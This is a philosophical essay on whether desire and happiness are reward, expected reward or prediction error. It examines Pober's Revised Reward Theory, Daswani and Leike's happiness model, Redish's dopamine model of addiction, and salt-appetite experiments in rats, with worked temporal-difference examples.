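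Rutledge's team modelled happiness as a weighted sum of three quantities. The weights, which came from a similar experiment in a brain scanner, were 0.52 for sure rewards, 0.35 for the expected value of a gamble, and 0.8 for the prediction error at its outcome. Winning 20 points on a gamble between 20 and 0, which has an expected value of 10, adds 0.35 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 11.5 to the model's score. Winning 20 on a gamble between 20 and −20, which has an expected value of 0, adds 0.8 × 20 = 16. The same win therefore adds more when the player expected less, although the expected value also adds to the score.

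The part that counts might itself come from a prediction error, because a good gamble is good news when it appears on the screen. If the errors at the offer and the outcome had equal weight, both wins would add the same amount, since the errors would sum to the reward, as they do in the juice example. On these weights, though, happiness responds more to surprise at the outcome than to surprise at the offer.

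Daswani and Leike removed 762 players whose ratings never changed after the first and compared four models on the remaining 17,658. The table gives each model's average correlation with a player's reported happiness and the median share of the variation in happiness it explained.

| Model of happiness | Mean correlation | Median share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Prediction error, with losses weighing more than gains | 0.60 | 0.39 |
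| Rutledge's weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Accumulated reward | 0.59 | 0.35 |

Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive. The average round was worth only 5.5 points, while a player could gain or lose up to 220. Players' expectations were therefore near zero, which made the prediction error almost the same as the reward. To distinguish the two, an experiment has to lead people to expect large rewards and then sometimes give them exactly what they expected.

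Elsewhere in the paper, Daswani and Leike cite Rutledge's experiment as showing that reward and happiness can't be the same, with a p-value below 0.0001. But with thousands of players, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and in their own comparison accumulated reward did slightly better than the plain prediction error. It also isn't clear what the players were rating. Daswani and Leike fitted a number for how quickly past rounds stopped mattering to each player, and for most players it was close to either 0 or 1. They suggest that the question may have been ambiguous, so that some people reported how they felt just then and others how the game had gone so far. Schroeder's theory concerns the feeling of the moment, so these data are at best indirect evidence about it.

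Daswani and Leike find better support in studies of people after lottery wins, accidents, marriage and divorce. In most cases these people returned to roughly their earlier level of happiness after a while, as expected if they had learned to predict their new circumstances. The definition doesn't explain why some people settle at a higher level than others. These studies also concern happiness over months or years, and a lottery winner whose general happiness has returned to normal may still enjoy every expensive dinner.

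### A learner that predicts perfectly

Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero, whatever it does. Such an agent's estimate V(s) is the true average of r + γV(s′), so its prediction errors average to zero. If nothing in its world is random, every error is zero, and the agent could get everything it wants for as long as it exists without ever being happy.

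The trained learner in the juice example has an error of 1 every time the light comes on because we fixed the value before the light at 0. It isn't an exception, since it doesn't fully know its world. Suppose instead that the learner knows the light has a 10 per cent chance of coming on at a certain moment. It then expects 0.1, so its error is 0.9 if the light comes on and −0.1 if not. Its average error is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, because frequent slight disappointments offset the rare delights.

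On Schroeder's theory of pleasure, an informed creature would likewise have no pleasure on balance, but its desires would be as strong as ever because juice would still contribute 1. This is acceptable if pleasure is only a signal of change, but if pleasure makes life go well, it is hard to believe that complete knowledge of a delightful world would remove it. The result is more plausible for surprise and excitement than for enjoyment in general.

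Happiness in this sense also depends on what an agent compares its rewards with. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 and another gives 4, and an agent takes each half the time. If it estimates the value of its actual behaviour, it expects 7, and its prediction errors of +3 and −3 average zero. If it estimates the value of the best behaviour, as some common algorithms do, it expects 10, and its errors of 0 and −6 average −3. The two agents act alike and receive the same rewards, but the second is unhappy. The reward theory implies that they have the same intrinsic desires, which seems right.

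Pessimism could also make an agent happy, though it can backfire. Daswani and Leike describe a world in which an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or accept a loss of 1 to reach a place that gives a reward of 2 at every step. A pessimist never moves and has a happiness of zero, while an optimist is unhappy for one step and then happy until its estimates catch up with the rewards it receives.

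Pessimism more reliably makes an agent happy, by Daswani and Leike's definition, if the agent never revises it in light of evidence. If the agent's estimate stays at −10 everywhere, with γ at 0.9, its prediction error in a step that brings no reward is 0 + 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, so it would be happy at every such step. But because it would estimate the same value for every place, it would have no way to find juice.

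## Expected reward as a third candidate

An agent that wants juice needs to know where to look, and it can learn this from its estimates of expected reward. These estimates also rise before the agent acts, when a desire should be influencing what it does. Pober therefore proposes a Revised Reward Theory in a paper that *Erkenntnis* accepted in November 2024. He agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system, but they think people want what they will find rewarding when they get it, while he thinks people want what their reward systems predict will be rewarding. He thinks the choice between these theories matters in practice, above all for how much we should blame addicts.

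### Marge and Homer

Pober starts with two imaginary people. Marge has never eaten frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. At a dinner party she tries them to avoid upsetting her host. She loves them and from then on orders them whenever she can. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet.

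Suppose a high reward is worth 1. Marge expected 0 and got 1, so her prediction error was +1. Homer expected 1 and got 0, so his was −1.

| Person and time | Expected reward | Reward on eating | Original theory | Revised theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge before her first bite | 0 | 1 | wants frog legs | doesn't want them |
| Marge a year later | 1 | 1 | wants frog legs | wants them |
| Homer before his bite | 1 | 0 | doesn't want the bar | wants it |
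| Homer after many more bars | 0 | 0 | doesn't want the bar | doesn't want it |

The theories disagree only until expectations match rewards. Pober thinks that during that time the original theory is wrong about what both people want, because Marge didn't want frog legs all along and Homer very much wanted the bar he was unwrapping.

Pober infers what the original theory implies from the sign of the learning signal, positive for Marge and negative for Homer, but the sign is not a reliable guide. If the bar had been worth 0.3 to Homer, his prediction error would have been −0.7, but the bar would still have contributed 0.3 to it, so on the original theory he would have wanted the bar a little. The only reason the theory implies he did not want the bar is that it gave him no reward.

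Pober allows that his opponents could reply that both people are mistaken about what they desire. Perhaps Marge has always wanted things that taste like chicken, and didn't know that frog legs do. Perhaps Homer wants a certain taste, and wrongly believes that a Milky Way has it. Schroeder expected his theory to reveal desires that nobody had suspected, so he could accept that reply.

If Homer wants a taste and believes the bar will provide it, he wants the bar as a means to the taste. So, contrary to Pober, he can still have wanted a Milky Way on the original theory, just not for its own sake. But this reply assumes that the bar no longer has the taste he remembers. If the recipe is the same and Homer's palate has changed, he gets that taste and finds it unrewarding. The reward theorist would then have to say that he wanted something else, such as the pleasure the taste used to give him.

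The reply works for Marge only if frog legs taste like something she already likes. If they taste like nothing she has ever eaten, the reward theorist could say either that she always wanted a taste she couldn't have imagined or that she formed the desire at the first bite. The review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the theory in the second way, with the reward system causing us to form an intrinsic desire for a new food when we try it and find it rewarding. Most people would say this about Marge, but it faces the same difficulty as the miser's love of money, since learning changes V and not r. It could be made to fit by using Schroeder's suggestion that a desire includes the capacity to represent its object. Part of Marge's desire would then have been missing before the first bite, because she could not yet represent the taste.

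Pober's theory has more trouble with desires people are born with. Schroeder's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that desires for hugs, gentle touches and adequate nutrition may be innate. A newborn that nobody has held has had no chance to learn what predicts being held, so on Pober's theory it doesn't yet want to be held. Pober says that his theory leaves out very few rewards, only those that we have no idea we will like. That may be true for adults, but the theory could leave out nearly all of a newborn's rewards, unless evolution has supplied some expectations.

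Intuitions about Marge and Homer don't favour expected reward in particular. *Desire's Own Reasons*, for example, treats a desire as a cluster of things: being motivated to pursue something, being disposed to feel good about the prospect of it, and having it on one's mind. Homer seems to have all of these before he bites, while Marge has none. Pober uses the two cases only to motivate his theory, which rests on a different argument.

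### Cues and the signals they produce

Pober defines desire at two levels. At the level of the person, desiring P means expecting, through one's reward system, that P will be rewarding. At the level of the reward system, the desire is a standing readiness to produce a learning signal in response to cues for P. A monkey wants juice if its reward system responds to signs that juice is coming.

The words "through one's reward system" exclude mere beliefs. Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish intellectual expectations, which are beliefs, from visceral ones, which reflect the reward system's predictions. Marge believed she would hate frog legs, whereas Homer's expectation showed in his watering mouth. Pober counts only visceral expectations. So if a trusted friend tells you frog legs are delicious, you don't want them for their own sake until the news changes your reward system's predictions.

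This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because cues are so common. Pober cites the neuroscientist Roy Wise's example of a banana, whose yellow skin comes to predict the fruit's taste and effects. He also suspects that the monkeys in Schultz's experiments already treated the arrival of juice as a cue for drinking it. That would explain why, early in training, their neurons fired when the juice arrived, before they drank it.

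In the juice example, the trained learner's signal at the light is a prediction error (δ) of 1, which equals the newly expected reward, V(light). Pober's definition for the person therefore concerns V, and his definition for the reward system concerns δ. The example doesn't distinguish the two quantities, because both are 1.

Expected reward and prediction error differ when the learner already expects something. If a bell always rings before the light, for example, δ at the light is 0 but the learner still expects 1. If the learner was expecting 3 and lowers its expectation to 1 when the light appears, δ is 0 + 1 − 3 = −2, though the learner presumably still wants the juice.

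We can fix this by asking how much the light contributes to the error, as Schroeder's definition did for fully predicted juice. Without the light, and with nothing else to look forward to, the error in the last case would have been 0 + 0 − 3 = −3. The light therefore contributes 1, which is V(light), whatever the learner expected beforehand. On Schroeder's theory, the desire for juice is whatever makes juice contribute to the error through r. On Pober's, it is whatever makes cues for juice contribute through V(s′), so neither theory treats the error itself as a desire.

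Pober also does better to identify the active desire with V, the expected reward, than with the prediction error. If ten seconds pass between the light and the juice, and γ = 1, the expected reward stays at 1 throughout, but the error occurs only when the light comes on. A monkey still reaching for the lever five seconds later still wants juice. The GABA neurons that stayed active from the cue until the outcome fit this lasting desire better than the dopamine neurons, which fired in brief bursts.

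But V(light) is only a number, and it doesn't indicate what the reward will be. Pober requires a real link in the brain between the cue and the thing desired, and the learner in the juice example has no such link. If we replaced the juice with food worth the same amount, V(light) and all the errors would stay the same. On Pober's theory, then, this learner doesn't want juice, even though it expects reward. To want juice, it would also have to store what the light leads to. Rats seem able to learn this, so the problem is not serious for the theory as an account of animals, but it does mean that expected reward alone cannot determine what a desire is for.

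### The timing argument

Pober's main argument concerns when each part of the reward system is active. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Occurrent desires cause people to try to get things, so they must be active before people get those things.
2. The reward system registers the received reward from a thing only when the person gets or consumes it, whereas expected reward rises as soon as the person has a sign that the thing is coming.
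3. An occurrent desire is the activity of a standing desire, just as a shining bulb is a bulb that someone has switched on.
4. Standing desires must therefore be states of the part of the system that computes expected reward.

The third premise is essential because Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is about standing desires. Without that premise, they could accept that received reward comes too late to cause action and deny that this matters. Pober also finds it curious that they choose the reward system for its role in causing action but don't ask which of its states plays that role.

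The premise about received reward is open to question. Schroeder's theory is about representations of P, and a person can represent something without having received it. On Carruthers's account, the brain also evaluates outcomes that people only imagine. *Mental Imagery* (Nanay 2023) argues that people represent the goals of their desires with mental images. One piece of evidence is that tasks that occupy visual working memory weaken desires, and strong desires make people worse at those tasks. Nanay also cites a 2019 study by Benoit and colleagues, in which people who visualised an emotionally charged event in a neutral place came to associate the place with the emotion. If people can learn from imagined outcomes in this way, something in the brain evaluates those outcomes before they happen. However, the study concerned emotion and doesn't show that the reward input itself responded.

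Pober could answer that any response to imagined juice is a prediction, and so belongs to expected reward. That describes the response fairly, but doesn't settle which lasting state underlies it. Suppose a monkey plans by imagining that it presses the lever and then imagining the juice. It evaluates the imagined taste by the same rule that assigns the real taste a reward of 1, and so expects a reward of 1. This expectation ends when the planning does, but the monkey remains sensitive to juice as a reward, and on the original theory that sensitivity is its desire for juice. So even if every occurrent desire is a state of expected reward, the standing desire behind it could be a sensitivity to reward.

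The learner in the juice example doesn't plan. It stores V(light) and consults it when the light comes on, so its sensitivity to juice is not active at that moment. But that sensitivity could still motivate the learner because it shaped the stored expectation. Like the electrician who wired Dretske's thermostat, it explains why the trigger, here the light, has the effect it does.

Schroeder's encyclopedia entry describes occurrent desires broadly enough to allow this, since the effect that makes a desire occurrent doesn't have to be conscious or successful. A desire for a new inkstand might be occurrent because it makes someone clumsy enough to break the old one. On this description, a standing desire becomes occurrent whenever it is having an effect, even without a characteristic burst of activity.

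It is doubtful, though, that past wiring counts as having an effect now. Suppose the monkey loses its sensitivity to juice overnight, so juice would now give it a reward of 0. The next morning it reaches for the lever as eagerly as ever, because V(light) is still 1. The sensitivity no longer exists, so it cannot be playing a role in the monkey's mind. A reward theorist has to say the monkey is acting on an expectation left over from a desire it used to have. Pober can say more simply that the monkey still wants juice and is about to be disappointed.

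Pober's argument is strongest for learners that rely on stored values. For learners that plan by imagining rewards, his opponents can accept his claims about timing and still identify standing desires with sensitivity to reward. Humans plausibly do some of both, and if so, the argument doesn't show that all standing desires are states of expected reward.

Neurons can also be active at the right time without causing an action. The GABA neurons are active between the cue and the reward, but experimenters have shown that they inhibit dopamine neurons, and they may have no direct part in making the animal reach. Pober needs evidence that expected reward makes the animal move, not just that it rises beforehand.

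Finally, some occurrent desires involve no expectation of getting anything. A man adrift on a raft may long for fresh water while knowing that none is coming. Pober could say that the thought of water raises the man's visceral expectation despite what he believes, just as the wrapper made Homer's mouth water. That reply is plausible for water but less so for the desire never to have been born, since nothing could be a cue for its satisfaction. Pober might have to call that a wish, as some defenders of the action theory do.

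### Wanting something and expecting to get it

Expected reward depends on both how likely a reward is and how good it would be. If juice follows the light only one time in ten, V(light) settles around 0.1. The monkey may not bother to press a lever for such a low chance of juice, but that doesn't necessarily mean it wants juice a tenth as much as before. Delay has the same effect. With γ at 0.9, delaying the juice by ten steps multiplies its expected value by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

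Schroeder's encyclopedia entry makes a similar point with the example of someone who wants a child, Cecilia, to do well. This person may be more ready to help her when the benefit is immediate than when it is a month away, and when wide awake than when sleepy. The strength of the person's desire doesn't seem to change in these cases. Schroeder thinks learning-based theories have an advantage here because they can separate the strength of a desire from its effects on action. A theory that measures desire by V loses much of this advantage, because V changes with the probability and delay of the reward.

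Pober could build a better version from his own description of the reward system. He says the system stores a value for each kind of thing it has encountered and combines these values with probabilities to calculate how much reward to expect. He also notes, citing Schultz, that the system may represent value and uncertainty separately. A desire for juice could then be the stored value of juice, which stays at 1 however unlikely juice becomes. This fits the claim that to desire P is to expect P to be rewarding, which doesn't require one to expect P. The man on the raft can assign a high value to water without expecting to get any.

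However, the stored value is not V(light), and the timing argument no longer favours it so clearly. Like the planning monkey's sensitivity to reward, it is a lasting state that the brain can use to compute expectations. But the animal learns the stored value from experience, so that value can be wrong about how rewarding juice will be, whereas the sensitivity determines how rewarding the juice actually is. Pober and his opponents also disagree about whether a desire can be wrong in this way.

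### Whether a desire can be true or false

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desire with expected reward and rejected the idea. Pober quotes them as saying, "Predictions are true or false; they make claims about how the world will be." They hold that desires are neither true nor false and make no such claims.

Philosophers describe this contrast as a difference in direction of fit, which Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated in *Intention* (1957) with a shopping list. The shopper's list prescribes what should go into his basket, while a detective who follows him writes a list that should match what he buys. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's. Lauria and Deonna include this view of desire's direction of fit among the dogmas they want philosophers to reconsider. Received reward doesn't raise the problem, because on Arpaly and Schroeder's view it determines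 how much reward the creature is getting, so it cannot misrepresent the amount.

Pober's reply draws on Nanay's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic direction of fit. Intrinsic direction of fit concerns whether a state represents something by describing it or by prescribing it, while extrinsic direction of fit concerns what the state does, or what a person should do with it. Pober imagines someone who both believes and desires that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. Both states represent the same sunny day in the same way. If the day turns out overcast, the person should give up the belief, but should have used a weather machine to satisfy the desire if one had been available. This difference is extrinsic, so the two states can have the same intrinsic direction of fit.

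Nanay argues that desires represent their goals with mental images, which describe their objects as perception does. In *Between Perception and Action*, Nanay (2013) had instead listed desires among the states that prescribe. Pober needs only the weaker claim that beliefs and desires represent in the same way. Schroeder can't easily reject this claim, because he holds that beliefs and desires get their contents from the same capacities. But Nanay considers his account compatible with Schroeder's theory too, since a state can drive reward learning without prescribing anything. So the distinction between describing and prescribing removes an objection to Pober's theory without counting against Schroeder's.

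Pober's example also differs from his theory. In the example, the belief and the desire about Boston are both about sunshine. But the reward system's prediction is about how rewarding juice will be, whereas a desire for juice is satisfied when the juice comes. Homer got his Milky Way, which satisfied his desire, but the prediction that he would find it rewarding was false. Pober could say that the desire is for the thing whose reward the system predicts, but he would then need to treat the prediction as the way Homer wants the bar, not as what he wants.

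A more serious difficulty is that expected reward behaves like a belief by Pober's own extrinsic standard. When the expected juice doesn't come, the learning rule lowers V(light) from 1 to 0.5. The learner revises its state to fit the world, which Pober says we should do with beliefs and not with desires. He can answer that expected reward also moves an animal to get juice, and so has a desire-like role too. That would make it one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, like the call "Dinner!", which people use both to announce that dinner is ready and to tell others to come.

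The stored value of juice is a better candidate here too. A desire for juice should survive a morning without juice, though it may reasonably fade if juice comes and tastes bad, as Homer's desire for Milky Ways presumably did. But V(light) falls in both cases. A learner that stores the value of juice separately from its probability can lower only the probability when no juice comes, and lower the value when the juice tastes bad.

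Even so, a prediction may be only part of a desire. In his 2013 book, Nanay divided the mental state behind an action into a part that represents the world and a part that moves us to act, but left the second part unexplained. The learner in the juice example predicts reward but doesn't act, because it has no actor. If wanting requires being moved to act, Pober has to explain how an expectation of reward moves an animal. If wanting doesn't require this, he loses much of his reason for preferring the signal that comes before action.

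Other philosophers have argued that desires can be correct or incorrect. On The Brains Blog, Carruthers writes that a desire represents the adaptive value of an option, correctly or incorrectly, and that only the resulting intention is directed at changing the world. De Font Reaulx takes the value function in reinforcement learning to be a long-term expectation of basic value, not of the reward signals themselves. On Pober's theory, the creature estimates reward itself, so the reward it receives still determines whether its desires are accurate. When Homer bites into the bar and gets no reward, he discovers that his desire was a mistake. Schroeder would say that Homer was mistaken about what he wanted.

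## Addiction and salt appetite as test cases

A few more disappointing Milky Ways would correct Homer's expectation, and the theories would then no longer differ about what he wants. They continue to differ if something keeps expected reward from ever settling at the right level, as addictive drugs may do. They also differ if a creature starts to seek something before it has had any reward from it, as salt-deficient rats do.

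### A prediction that keeps rising

Cocaine, nicotine and heroin all raise dopamine levels. If a burst of dopamine is a prediction error, these drugs can produce an error even when the user gets exactly the reward she expected. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built this effect into temporal-difference learning. With γ = 1, his formula for the error is

δ = max[r + V(s′) − V(s) + D, D].

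D is the dopamine signal that the drug produces by its own chemical action, and "max" means the larger of the two bracketed quantities. If the reward is at least as good as expected, the error is the ordinary error plus D. If the reward is worse than expected, the error is just D. The error on taking the drug is therefore never less than D, so the user's expectation keeps rising.

Suppose a cue, such as the sight of a pipe, always comes before the drug. Let the drug's reward be 1, D be 0.2 and the learning rate α be 0.5.

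| Use | Reward input | Expected reward at the cue | Error at the drug | Expected reward if D were simply added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.2 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.65 | 0.2 | 1.20 |

From the fourth use on, the user expects more than she gets, but the error is still 0.2, so her expectation rises by another 0.1 each time. By the hundredth use, the cue makes her expect more than ten times the reward the drug gives.

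The last column shows why Redish's model needs the maximum. If the drug added 0.2 to every error, the expectation would level off at 1.2, where an ordinary error of −0.2 cancels the drug's contribution. The user would learn as if the drug were worth 1.2, for the same reason that a laser that adds a constant to the error has the same effect as extra reward.

In his simulations, Redish used a D of only 0.025 with a reward of 1, so a new user takes the drug mainly for its reward and compulsion builds up slowly. He also thinks it highly unlikely that the expectation grows without limit, because the body compensates for repeated doses. In another version, each dose makes dopamine 1 per cent less effective, and the values stay finite while the results remain similar. That version also shrinks the reward input, which falls to about 37 per cent of its original size (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100 doses.

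### What the user wants by the hundredth use

If desire is reward, the user in the table wants the drug as much as she did the first time. In the version with weakening dopamine, she wants it less than she did at first. If desire is expected reward, she wants it more than ten times as much as the reward warrants.

Prediction error gives no single answer. The error at the drug has fallen from 1.2 to 0.2, which would mean that she wanted the drug most before she was addicted. The two repairs to this view, which both turned out to measure reward in the juice example, now disagree. One uses the error that an unexpected dose would produce, which is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 however often she has used the drug. The other adds up the errors from cue to drug, which gives 10.65 + 0.2 = 10.85, and this sum grows with every use. In the juice example, the juice later subtracted whatever the light had added to the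 sum, but the drug prevents that subtraction.

Schroeder's definition runs into the same problem. At the hundredth use, the error is 0.2 if she gets the drug and −10.65 if she sees the cue and gets nothing, so the drug contributes 10.85 to the learning signal. Taken literally, the definition implies that her desire has grown enormously. Schroeder also cannot count only what the drug contributes through r, because by this stage the error is 0.2 whether r is 1 or 0. He has to measure r itself, or the difference r would make to someone who expected nothing, which is still 1.

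He has a principled reason to leave out D. On his theory, representations of the desired thing produce the signal, but cocaine produces D by acting on dopamine, whether or not the user represents having taken it. A user who wrongly believed she had just had a dose would get no D, and someone who took cocaine unknowingly would still get it.

The heroin addicts in Lamb and colleagues' study, who worked for a morphine dose that others rated as worthless, may be an even purer case. In Redish's model, a drug can attract someone without ever having rewarded her. With r = 0 and D = 0.2, the expectation rises by 0.1 with each use from the start, so it reaches 3 after 30 uses. Reward theorists would then say that she doesn't want the drug, at least not for its own sake, whereas Pober would say that she wants it a good deal.

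However, we can't conclude from Lamb's experiment that r was 0. The addicts wouldn't press for saline, so even the smallest dose must have had some effect on them in the first few days of the week, but that effect could have been a little reward or a little D.

### Whether drugs escape blocking

Redish's model makes the unusual prediction that drugs should not show blocking. Blocking depends on the error being 0 once the first cue predicts the reward. If the first cue predicts a drug, the error is still 0.2, so an added cue should gain value on every trial.

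Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 and found that blocking did occur with a drug as the reward. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) reviews this result and another that also conflicts with his 2004 model. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. On the 2004 model, the remaining lever should still have gained value, because every dose produces a positive error, but the rats' behaviour didn't fit this prediction.

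Later evidence is more favourable to Redish. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* reports an experiment in which Jaffe and colleagues gave 134 rats either food or nicotine after a cue for ten days, then added a second cue for four more days. The rats could then press a lever to turn on the second cue. In the food group, 59 per cent of the presses were on that lever if the first cue had already predicted the food, and 69 per cent if it had not. This difference was significant, so there was blocking. The nicotine group showed no significant difference.

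Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. In their abstract, Jaffe and colleagues describe the result as true of nicotine in general, but Redish reports that most of the rats showed normal blocking with nicotine and only the high responders did not. He takes this to support his model for a minority of animals, just as only a minority of people who try a drug become addicted. His suggestion is reasonable, but he made it after the first tests had failed, and testing it requires an experiment that identifies the vulnerable animals beforehand.

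Redish's formula may describe what happens when something forces dopamine neurons to fire, as the laser seemed to do in the experiment by Usypchuk and colleagues. Cocaine may not override the subtraction this way in most animals. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) keeps much of Redish's model but assumes that long-term use raises the level a reward must exceed to count as a reward, and it predicts that blocking will occur with cocaine.

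The model also predicts that an experienced user will have two dopamine surges, one at the cue and one at the drug. Phillips and colleagues had already reported both in rats trained with cocaine. But in 2009 Aragona and colleagues found that the surges occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, the cue surge in the core and the drug surge in the shell. The review *Disordered gambling* describes tests of the idea in humans as more equivocal.

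The model does worst at explaining what happens when the drug stops. Someone who expects 10.65 and gets nothing has an error of −10.65, so her expectation halves. After five such omissions it would be 0.33, well below the drug's actual reward, but people relapse after years without a drug. Redish acknowledged this weakness in 2004. One explanation is that dopamine neurons fail to signal the negative errors. Takahashi and colleagues recorded from these neurons in rats that had previously given themselves cocaine, and when an expected reward failed to arrive, the neurons did not reduce their firing as they normally would. If expectations rose normally but hardly fell, they would end up too high even without D.

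Blocking matters to the philosophical dispute because a drug that shows normal blocking may simply be a large reward that the user predicts correctly, as in the last column of the table. Her expectation would then not be inflated, and she would count as wanting the drug a lot whether desire is identified with reward or with expected reward.

### Two prices for cocaine

Other experiments suggest that a single number cannot measure how much an animal wants a drug. In one test that Redish describes, the first dose of cocaine requires one press of a lever, the second two, the third four, and so on until the rat gives up. Rats will press more times for cocaine than for saccharin in this test. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory offered the same rats a choice between the two, they reliably took the saccharin. Redish thinks that the tests engage different decision systems, one that stores the value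 of pressing and one that evaluates the outcome of pressing each lever.

*Conditioned stimuli associated with cocaine* reports a similar split. Rats chose grain over cocaine on about 70 to 80 per cent of trials. The experimenters then let the rats press without reward until they stopped, and brought back the cues that had accompanied each reward. The cocaine cue revived more pressing than the grain cue did. Grain and sucrose showed no such split, since the rats preferred sucrose and its cue also revived more pressing.

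This looks like good evidence for Arpaly and Schroeder's view that a drug's cues move an animal more than the drug's reward would justify. The evidence is only indirect, because a rat choosing between levers is also acting on expectations. Pober would have to say either that the rats expected more from grain when choosing and more from cocaine when they encountered the cue, or that one of the two behaviours doesn't express a desire.

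People can also become addicted without any unusual learning signal. Redish mentions a teenager who smokes because he wrongly believes it will make him attractive, and an addict who robs a shop to pay for drugs, which takes planning and not just habit. He now regards addiction as a symptom with many possible causes. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) suggests that current models may be fundamentally misaligned with addiction as people live it. If either is right, a theory of desire should not assume that every addict has an inflated expectation.

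### Desire and blame

Arpaly and Schroeder make such an assumption when they argue that addicts are less to blame for what they do. On their theory of responsibility, an action reflects on a person to the extent that it comes from intrinsic desires that make up good or ill will. They accept that addicts want their drugs for their own sake. But chronic use raises the expected reward, not the reward itself, and they identify desire with the reward. They conclude, in a passage Pober quotes, that the addict's motivation is "out of proportion to how much [the drug] is intrinsically desired".

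Suppose two people each steal from a friend to buy cocaine, and each has a motivation of strength 5. One loves cocaine, and her desire for it has strength 5. The other is an addict whose desire has strength 1, and an inflated expectation adds the other 4. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, the addict is less blameworthy because most of his motivation did not come from his desire.

Pober replies that if desire is expected reward, both thieves want cocaine to degree 5, and the argument fails. He takes no position on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of responsibility, and he thinks there are probably other grounds for excusing addicts.

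The reply is correct, but the argument has a problem even if desire is reward. Homer's expectation of his Milky Way was 1 and its reward was 0. If he had stolen the bar, all of his motivation would have been in excess of his desire for it, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that Homer's mistake came from ordinary learning, whereas a drug has interfered with the addict's. That seems a much better reason to excuse the addict. But Pober can accept it too, since a person might also be less responsible for a desire that a chemical produced by bypassing normal learning.

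It is also unclear whether calling the excess a desire makes the addict any worse. Suppose he cares about his friend to degree 3. That is true on both theories, which differ only on how much he wants cocaine. If what we blame people for is caring too little about others, the strength of a competing desire may matter less than the dispute suggests.

Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, base their judgment on how hard the desire is to resist. They argue that resisting it is very hard but seldom impossible. Smokers wait until the end of a flight, and pilots and anaesthetists who would lose their jobs after a failed drug test are remarkably good at giving up. Most addicts stop by their mid-thirties, often with little help. Moral judgments should take account of the difficulty, and they can do so whether or not all of the motivation is desire.

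Pober acknowledges a further problem with the evidence. The claim that addicts overestimate their reward comes from work by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who don't think the brain structures in question compute expected reward. Pober says he is translating their findings into his own terms. If Berridge and Robinson are right, addicts may be too strongly attracted to the drug and its cues without predicting too much reward, even viscerally. Berridge's best evidence that attraction can change without new learning comes from studies of salt appetite.

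### A lever that predicts disgusting salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) repeatedly showed rats a metal lever just before the rats tasted a solution as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then depleted the rats' bodies of sodium for the first time in their lives and showed them the lever again. The first time they saw it in this state, the rats jumped at the lever and gnawed it, although they had always found such intense saltiness disgusting.

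Let the reward from the salty taste be −1 in a normal rat and +1 in a depleted one. By the end of training, the stored value of the lever is −1. When a depleted rat sees the lever, it hasn't yet tasted any salt, so the error is

δ = 0 + (−1) − 0 = −1.

Both the expectation and the error would lead the rat to keep away. Every earlier error at the salt was also negative or zero, so an actor that had learned from those errors would have no inclination to approach. The ordinary learner would need to taste the salt again to learn that it had become rewarding. The error on the first taste would be 1 − (−1) = 2, which with α = 0.5 would raise the lever's value only to 0, so it would take a second taste to make the value positive.

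The reward view gives the most natural description of the rat at the moment it sees the lever. The rat's body now turns the taste of salt into a positive reward, so the rat wants salt, although it has never liked any. The view that identifies desire with the stored expectation and the simple prediction-error view both imply that the rat still wants to avoid salt. The repaired prediction-error view, which defines desire by the error that unexpected salt would produce, gives the right answer because that error measures reward.

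But the reward view doesn't yet explain why the rat moves. The rat has received no salt, so r is 0. Schroeder's treatment of hunger doesn't help much. He would presumably say that the rat wants its sodium to stay near a set point and wants salt as a means to that. The rat would then need something like a belief that salt restores sodium, which would have to be innate because the rat had never been depleted before and so had no chance to learn it.

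### Recomputing the value of salt

One possible repair is to include the state of the body in the learner's description of its situation. "Lever while depleted" is then a different state from "lever while normal", and the bad memories don't apply to it. However, the rat has never been in the new state, so that state still has whatever value the learner started with. If that value is 0, the rat should ignore the lever rather than leap at it.

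Another option is to let dopamine amplify everything the rat has learned. This could explain why an addict in an excited state finds a cue more attractive than usual. It can't explain the salt result, because the lever's learned value is negative, and amplifying it would make the rat avoid the lever more.

Planning comes closer to explaining why a salt-depleted rat approaches the lever. In an example of Redish's, a rat that thinks ahead from a lever to cheese stops pressing once experimenters have paired cheese with a drug that causes nausea. A depleted rat might similarly think ahead from the lever to the salt. But the cheese rat has already been sick, whereas the only value the salt rat has learned for salt is −1. If it planned using that value, it would stay away.

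So the rat has to work out a new value for salt from the state of its body, using a rule that it didn't learn in the experiment:

V(lever) = P(salt | lever) × v(salt, body).

Here P(salt | lever) is the probability of salt given the lever, which the rat learned in training, and v is the value of salt to a body in a given state. If salt always follows the lever, V(lever) changes from −1 to +1 as soon as the body's state changes, and the error at the lever is now 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.

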